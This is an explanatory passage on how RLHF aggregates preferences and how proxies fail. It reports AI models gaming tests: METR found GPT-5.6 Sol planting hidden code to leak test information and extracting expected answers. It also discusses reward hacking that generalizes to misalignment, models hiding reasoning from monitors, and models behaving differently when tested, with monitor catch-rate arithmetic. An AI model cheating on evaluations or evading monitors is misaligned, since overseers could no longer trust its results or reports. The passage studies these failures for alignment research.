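Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C (unrelated to the candidates in the earlier tables). Of the raters, 60% rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. Each answer's win rates against the other two add up to 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons reconciles them in a single set of scores: 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

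| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| A against C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

No set of scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores match the totals but get the winner of the first comparison wrong. Further training magnifies the error. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty for change makes k larger. If the model starts with equal probabilities and k is 10, the trained model gives B more than 95% of the time.

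A designer who wanted the majority's choice would have the wrong target. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because we used the exact percentages, but changing only the aggregation rule would, because A wins if we count majority victories. B's win also didn't come from exploiting the raters, since their choices recorded their real preferences.

The weights in the average matter as much as they did in the run where T3 crowded out the other tests. If developers draw both answers in each comparison from the same mixture, B has a higher Borda count than A when C makes up more than 20% of the mixture, and a lower one when C makes up less. Every rater thinks C is worse than B, yet C's share of the mixture determines whether A or B wins. If the model that supplies the answers keeps rephrasing C, the near-copies can have the same effect by raising C's total share. Halpern and colleagues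 describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, although someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

Repeating the process can reverse the result. After the training above, the model almost never produces C. If the developers collect new comparisons between the trained model's answers, nearly every pair of different answers is A against B, and raters prefer A in 60% of them. A reward model fitted to the new data would rank A first, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

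Routine data processing can change the rule too. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting. The result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so this step alone moves A to the top.

A real reward model also can't score each answer independently, because the same weights score them all. Halpern and colleagues explain a proof from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. Borda count never does this, so such a reward model follows yet another rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a further exception, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities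 if a single person labels each comparison.

All this supports Ficici's first premise, that a selection method has a solution concept whether or not anyone chose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes almost the same claim about alignment, that every training objective based on preferences "implicitly defines a collective decision rule". But RLHF uses Borda count only under the theorem's conditions, so a designer has to work out which rule the actual procedure follows.

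### Two standards in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their theorem on artificial data. The alternatives were numbers from 0 to 1. An alternative below 0.8 was worth its own number. One at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number if a hidden coin flip came up heads and nothing if it came up tails. On average, every alternative was therefore worth its own number, so 1 was the best.

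Borda count gives a different winner, an alternative just below 0.8. It wins about 90% of its comparisons because it loses only to higher numbers, and only on heads. The alternative 1 wins about 55%, counting ties as half a win. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

They then turned to a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the standard used for each comparison, so the standard is hidden context.

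To see the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
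|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. One version describes the range with a normal distribution and the other with probabilities for a set of fixed score levels. The cautious versions then judge an answer by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below. An answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so it does badly.

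When the two versions used average scores, they preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from changing how the range was converted into a score, not from estimating the range alone, as we would expect if the aggregation rule caused the problem.

These figures are for reward models, not chatbots trained with them. They also don't show that Borda count in particular was the problem, because any single score fitted to two conflicting standards has to be a compromise between them.

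### Choosing the rule openly

A designer can instead decide on a solution concept and then build the training around it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, chose the Nash equilibrium. Their method doesn't give each answer its own score. It trains a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

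π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

In our example, the solution is to give A every time, because A beats both other answers. This solution stays the same no matter how often C appears in the data, provided the preference model estimates each comparison accurately.

The difference is larger when majorities form a loop. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people and three answers. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent:

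- type 1 prefers answer 2 to answer 1
- type 2 prefers answer 1 to answer 3
- type 3 prefers answer 3 to answer 2.

If the types are equally common, each firm preference wins two thirds of its comparisons, as in a milder rock-paper-scissors, and the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If type 1 falls to 30% and the others rise to 35% each, the equilibrium moves only slightly, to 35%, 35% and 30%. In that case, reward training without a penalty for change would always give answer 1, but if type 1 became slightly more common than the others, it would always give answer 2.

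Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) credits an early version to Kreweras in 1965 and the general rule to Fishburn in 1984. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery and recommended maximal lotteries as a replacement for standard RLHF. They note that the lottery respects majorities and that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't distort it. According to Halpern and colleagues, though, near-copies can still change the lottery.

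Finding the equilibrium raises problems familiar from coevolution. Fictitious play converges only on average, so it would require storing a mixture of many large language models. Munos and colleagues instead train each new version against a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove, for a simplified setting with a separate probability for each answer, that the latest version itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with a penalty for change, so the developer can keep only that version.

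*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposed another method, self-play preference optimization, which scores each of a model's attempts by how often it beats the model's other attempts. This resembles a single-population coevolutionary algorithm, but its stated goal is an equilibrium. The experiments used continuous control tasks, such as simulated movement, rather than chatbots. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible source of instability in simple self-play and proposed a more stable version for language models.

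Munos and colleagues tested several methods on summarizing text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred their best Nash-trained model to an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play was about level with RLHF, at 48.9%. A model trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8% of its comparisons with RLHF, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. Munos and colleagues don't claim that Nash learning is superior, because the RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, and one of those two models may have been more accurate.

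An equilibrium also has limits as a goal. It guarantees winning at least half the time against any other policy, counting ties as half, but in our example it gives A to everyone, including the 40% who like A least. If users could see two answers and choose, offering A and B would give everyone their first choice, but drawing twice from the equilibrium would give A both times. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that drawing several answers from a Nash-trained model doesn't achieve the guarantee that training a model to offer a set can. Nash learning also isn't standard practice yet, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the links between these methods and voting theory rest on preprints.

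### How much satisfaction the votes can hide

The rules so far disagree about A and B, but the designer may want the answer that gives users the most satisfaction on average, which comparisons don't always reveal. In our example, the majority might value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A 0.6. If the majority valued B at only 0.1 and the minority at 0.3, B would average 0.18 and A would still average 0.6, yet everyone could rank the three answers exactly as before.

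In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how bad this can get by a method's distortion, which is the highest possible average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method achieves, in the worst case. In their model, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values, where β sets how reliably they choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, but picks one worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time.

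They proved that if each user makes one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 when β is 5. The limit holds for a large number of answers and even with unlimited users. To see why, suppose that 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08. But with β = 5, every comparison comes out at about 50%. Any rule based on these results has to guess, although one answer is two and a half times as good as the rest.

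Maximal lotteries match the limit exactly. Borda count does worse, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the limit, which is 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the limit.

The gap grows much larger when the model has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy that is equally close, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which one answer is common in the comparisons but very rare in the starting model. The other two answers are scored almost entirely on comparisons with the common one. The trained model can't move far enough to use the common answer, so it has to choose between the other two, and their scores rank them in the wrong order. If developers choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion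 can be unbounded.

These are worst cases, and the exponential case depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model. The results also don't show that Nash learning satisfies users more in an ordinary case. In the first version of our example, where the majority likes B almost as much as A, Borda count satisfies users more on average.

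Asking raters for slightly more information may help more than adopting a better voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The designer could then optimize whatever measure of welfare they prefer. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for comparisons among three answers.

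### The case for Borda count

Some designers would be happy with B. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable and penalizes those that divide them, which may suit a chatbot that serves everyone. Critics reply that it can favour bland answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count doesn't always conflict with ranking answers by average value. The two rankings match when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer.

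A defender of Borda count can argue that C is relevant. The 60% who prefer A to B rank nothing between them, while the 40% who prefer B to A rank C between them, which suggests that the minority cares more. The economist Eric Maskin published a defence along these lines in 2025. The argument is reasonable when the options are a fixed list of candidates, but weaker when C is there only because a language model happened to generate it.

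Every alternative rule also has drawbacks. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies to RLHF the impossibility theorems of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, which show that no rule can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once. A designer who chooses a rule openly still has to decide which requirements to give up.

### Raters who lie or make mistakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In our example, supporters of A could claim to prefer C to B. Each percentage point of raters who do this lowers B's total by 0.01 without changing A's, so A wins once more than 20% of all raters do it. That is just over a third of A's supporters. This is closer to gaming than B's win was, because the comparisons no longer record what the raters think. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure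 of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and others that takes the median of several fitted models and leaves raters little to gain by lying.

Raters' honest mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose one answer cites an invented study, another is plain and accurate, and every rater prefers the first because it looks better researched. Changing the voting rule would not help, because Borda count, the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries would all rank the first answer above the second. Adding raters who make the same mistake would not help either. This would be gaming if answers with more references had usually been better until training began to reward invented references.

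## What a wrong target and an exploited proxy each demand of AI specification

Suppose one chatbot gives answer B when most people prefer A, and another cites invented studies. Both score well despite answering badly, but changing the voting rule used to combine people's preferences would fix only the first.

A wrong target and an exploited proxy are both problems of specification, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. That is fairly easy when the task is to find traffic lights in a picture, but many goals don't fit into precise mathematical language. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so an AI system optimizes a stand-in, or proxy.

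In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind distinguished three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function, and the revealed specification is the goal that best describes how the system behaves. In the climbing game, the ideal specification was the pair with the highest payoff, a with a. The design specification was each part's average payoff with its current partners, and the revealed specification, based on the populations' behaviour, was b with b.

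A wrong target is a gap between ideal and design. A simulator that reports full pressure whenever two valves overlap is also such a gap, because the design includes the simulator and its faults. This scheme therefore groups the two failures together, as Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming does. It separates both from search failures, which are gaps between design and behaviour.

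Ficici's argument adds that designers may not know their own design specification, as in the run that ended with C.

### What the formal definitions separate

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy. Let π and π′ be two policies, or ways of acting, and let J₁ and J₂ be the total reward that a policy can expect under the true reward and the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are any two policies for which

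J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean.

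A proxy is harmless much less often when the robot can act at random. If the proxy still rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time scores 1.5, while a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 1. Yet the owner values the first robot's work at 1.5 and the second's at 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal.

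Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, and the definition doesn't distinguish a wrong target from an exploited proxy. Layout A has a higher average than B but a lower worst score, so the average is hackable for a designer who cares about the worst case. The faulty simulator is hackable too, since it ranks the overlapping valves above layouts that work. The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward changes nothing, and it doesn't depend on whether the score worked at first.

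*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimizing it yields a lower true reward than that policy did. This excludes scores that were never useful.

This definition still doesn't exclude layout A, although A exploits nothing. If the reference policy picks one of A, B, C and D at random, the average and worst scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.27, and the expected worst score is 2.75. Picking the layout with the highest average gives A, whose worst score is 0, so the average is hackable by this definition.

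Comparing two rankings doesn't show how each layout gets its score. Layout A gets its tens by keeping buildings supplied, which is what the score is supposed to measure, while the overlapping layout gets its score from a programming fault.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a score and a goal breaks, and the earlier cases include an example of each.

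| Variant | What breaks the link | Example | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects for noise | Lucky novices replace backgammon champions | Estimation failure |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship fails | Overlapping valves | Exploitation |
| Causal | The optimizer's own action changes the relationship | Selection fills the population with T3 | Wrong target |
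| Adversarial | Another agent pursues its own goal | Raters misreport their preferences | Exploitation |

The diagnoses in the last column are ours, and other examples of the same variant could get different ones. Some wrong targets, such as a valve layout's average score, don't appear in the table. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship, and the layout's average score never had much of a relationship with its safety under attack.

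Whether an exploit is extremal or adversarial depends on what finds it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat evolution as selection pressure, which needs no agent, so the overlapping valves are an extremal case when blind mutation produces them. Their adversarial variant requires an agent with its own goals, such as the people in a story about colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An AI system that read the simulator's code and overlapped the valves to get a high score would better fit the adversarial variant, even though the fault and the resulting layout would be the same.

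### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how a wrong target can do damage without anyone exploiting it. It has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug that programmers had already fixed in open-source software. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. The model's own fix counts only if it passes hidden tests taken from the original fix.

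OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of the original repair and so rejected many correct ones.
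- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The original programmers happened to choose that name, but the description never mentions it, so a working repair that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults, and its tests check for all three even though its description covers only one.

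The goal is a working repair, but these tests reward resemblance to one particular repair. Running them again would reject the same correct work, so this is not an estimation failure. The first competent programmer to attempt the problem would expose it, so it doesn't depend on an optimized candidate either. The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, but even if all the others were sound, the 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the benchmark.

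The audit also found behavior closer to exploitation. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem statements word for word, because the material is public and had entered the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. When a test rejects correct work, remembering the official answer becomes one of the few ways to pass, so a wrong target can make an exploit more valuable.

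### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a much clearer case of exploitation when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time people need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

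METR says a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

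The measured time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which may underrate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with programming skill for copying the answer. Discarding such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

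Even when everybody agrees that a candidate has exploited a measure, someone has to choose how to count the results, and that choice can change the answer more than twentyfold. METR says the amount of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### What stronger optimization does

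An exploit usually becomes more likely as the search gets stronger. Suppose one valve layout in 10,000 triggers the fault in the simulator. A search that tries 100 random layouts has a 1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 layouts the chance is 10%, with 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 the search almost certainly finds one. Until the search finds one, the simulator appears to work. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

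The severity of the collapse depends on how large the rare errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. A simulator that is always slightly inaccurate is much less dangerous than one that is nearly always right but occasionally reports a dry building as fully supplied.

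A wrong target can give the wrong answer at the first comparison, as the average does when it ranks A above B. In larger problems, stronger optimization can also make the results of a wrong target worse. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a proxy that omits some of the things the designer values. Under certain assumptions, optimizing that proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low, because the system keeps sacrificing what the proxy omits. Results that worsen under stronger optimization are therefore not enough to show that a proxy was exploited.

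A wrong target can also matter more as systems improve, even if its effect on each case stays the same. A benchmark with flawed problems can be useful for comparing weak models, but those problems may cause most of a strong model's failures. If a model solves none of the 82 flawed SWE-bench problems and scores 40%, they account for 27% of its failures. At 80.9%, the best score when OpenAI published its audit, they would account for 86%.

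### What repairs each failure

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks the specification against what people need. Detecting a wrong target requires validation, which can be done before any system runs. Someone who compared the SWE-bench test for get_annotation with the problem's description could have seen the mistake in advance.

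People can still miss flaws in a benchmark's tests, even when they look for them. Some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct repairs, and OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove them. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 problems remained. The 2026 audit found flaws that these reviewers had missed. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but according to the news site NeuronFeed, the company later found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, including overly strict tests. Everyone involved knew they wanted working code, but they still found it hard to write tests that required only that.

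Validation would probably miss the simulator's fault, because full pressure in every building is what the designer wants. Finding it requires trying to break the measure, for example by searching for layouts that score well but fail in a real network of pipes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply once optimization leaves the ordinary range.

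The usual remedy is to harden the measure and watch for new exploits. Better security around the hidden tests would have stopped some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but it wouldn't help a programmer whose correct fix fails the tests because of a name. Rewriting the tests to accept every correct fix would help that programmer but leave a security hole open.

Monitoring has to be strictest on tasks the model seldom solves honestly. Suppose cheating gets full marks if the monitor misses it and nothing if the monitor catches it. Cheating then has the higher expected score whenever the chance of escaping detection is higher than the chance of solving the task honestly. To remove the incentive, the monitor must catch more than 20% of cheating on a task the model solves honestly 80% of the time, and more than 95% on a task it solves 5% of the time.

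A monitor can also become part of the target. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Training that penalized suspicious reasoning might teach the model to hide it and keep cheating. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

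Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the options available to the system, limiting how hard it optimizes, or using methods that don't rely on optimization. They prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, though someone still has to find it. They also suggest training with a learned reward only in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment. These measures can reduce the damage from either kind of failure. A designer who stops optimization early may avoid the overlapping valves, but would still have to choose between A and B.

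### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Another approach is to build a system that doesn't take its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a robot must reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The designer tests it on maps with dirt and grass and writes a reward for those terrains. Later the robot meets lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that takes the reward literally might drive straight through it.

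In inverse reward design, the robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated reward if each of them were correct. The model assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training maps, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. (The proportions also depend on which other rewards the designer could have written.) Because those maps have no lava, a reward that penalizes lava and a reward that ignores it explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot therefore learns what grass is worth and remains uncertain about lava.

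The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the robot can take a five-step shortcut across a lava square or a nine-step detour. It assigns equal probability to three values for lava.

| True value of lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |

The shortcut averages −5, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward still takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, which leads it to take the detour. This caution would also make it avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. They suggest robots should eventually ask the designer.

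They also tested the method on exploitation. In one version, two sensors agree about the terrain on the training maps, but on new maps one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A literal robot may head for the lava because one sensor's reading gives it a high score. The cautious robot can't tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it goes to a target on which both agree. In simulations, the method entered lava less often than literal optimization did. This advantage was harder to achieve when the reward depended on a program that first sorted each square into a known type of terrain.

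The same idea helps explain the flaws in SWE-bench. The tests for get_annotation came from a repair that included a function with that name, so requiring the name could do no harm there. The benchmark then used those tests to judge every other repair, much as the robot applied its reward to terrain that nobody had considered. Someone who treated the tests as evidence of what the programmers wanted would conclude that the function had to work but that its name did not matter.

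Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward works reasonably well in the setting it was written for, so the method can't help if the reward already gives bad results there. It also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities that the robot considers. The experiments used simple grid worlds and rewards that were weighted sums of features, a setup very different from that of a chatbot or a programming assistant.

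### Is an exploited proxy just a wrong target found late?

A sceptic could say that the faulty simulator gave overlapping valves full marks from the start, so computing its score exactly and maximizing it perfectly would always have produced a useless layout. On this view, "exploited" only means that people were surprised, and the distinction between a wrong target and an exploited proxy describes what the designer knew, not the system itself.

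Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy that is hackable today was already hackable before training began, which supports the sceptic. They make a similar point about reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor. Some researchers separate tampering from other ways of gaming a reward, but a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering too, if its inputs recorded the effects. On this reasoning, any exploit would reflect an omission from the specification that enough foresight could have prevented.

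The distinction is still useful for repairs. A designer choosing between A and B has to decide how much a disaster matters, while a programmer repairing the simulator has to find out what it does when valves overlap, which doesn't require changing anyone's goals. But the sceptic can accept this and say the difference lies in how people respond. That seems right for an evolved valve layout, which has no access to the designer's wishes and is the same inside whether we call its high score an exploit or the result of a wrong target.

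A language model receives instructions as well as rewards. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of a model that learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. The cheating generalized to other misbehaviour, but it generalized differently when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

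This is difficult to explain if only the score matters. Permission to cheat doesn't fix the tests or change the reward for a successful hack, so by the sceptic's account the target was equally wrong in both cases. But permission does change how the hack relates to the instructions, because training then rewards the model for something people have allowed rather than something they apparently don't want. That difference affected what the model did elsewhere, so the distinction between exploiting a measure and meeting a target can describe more than the designer's surprise.

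The sceptic can reasonably reply that an instruction is just another input, and that changing the inputs during training changes what the model learns, whether or not it understands intent. The study doesn't settle whether it does. But even if the sceptic is right, predicting the model's behaviour requires knowing whether its instructions permitted the hack, and the reward function doesn't contain that information.

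Even with permission, code that passes by tricking the tests is still useless, so the developers also have to repair the measure. Better behaviour in ordinary evaluations may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the prompt triggers it. Developers who give permission during training should therefore test the model both with prompts that resemble the training and with prompts that don't.

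### What coevolution can't show

Coevolutionary algorithms are good evidence about what a scoring rule favours. Borda count's choice of B and collusion between players both follow from the payoffs and the selection rule, regardless of what the candidates know or intend. AI systems trained in a similar way can therefore fail in the same ways.

Coevolution is weaker evidence about what a trained system will do in a new situation. Anthropic's study suggests that two language models could get identical scores in training and then behave differently because they received different instructions. Evolved sorting networks can also differ on lists that weren't used to evolve them, but not because of instructions from the experimenter.

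A model that can read its instructions and inspect its surroundings may also find an exploit much sooner than blind mutation would. A program that could read the valve simulator's code, for example, might find the fault in one attempt instead of thousands. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the true quality of a model's answers changes as training optimizes harder for a learned reward. It excluded adversarial exploitation because models were then too weak for it, and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Four years later, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers and reasoning about the test environment.

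The same ability could help with wrong targets. Unlike an evolved candidate, a model could report that a test requires a name the description never mentions. But if training rewards only passing the test, a model that guesses the name gets more reward than one that reports the mistake. Developers who want such reports have to reward them, and then check that they are true.

Some diagnostic methods from coevolution also become less reliable for language models, including the test against opponents saved from early in a run. Unlike an evolved backgammon player, a language model might recognize a familiar test and behave differently during it, so a good result wouldn't show how it behaves when nobody is testing it.
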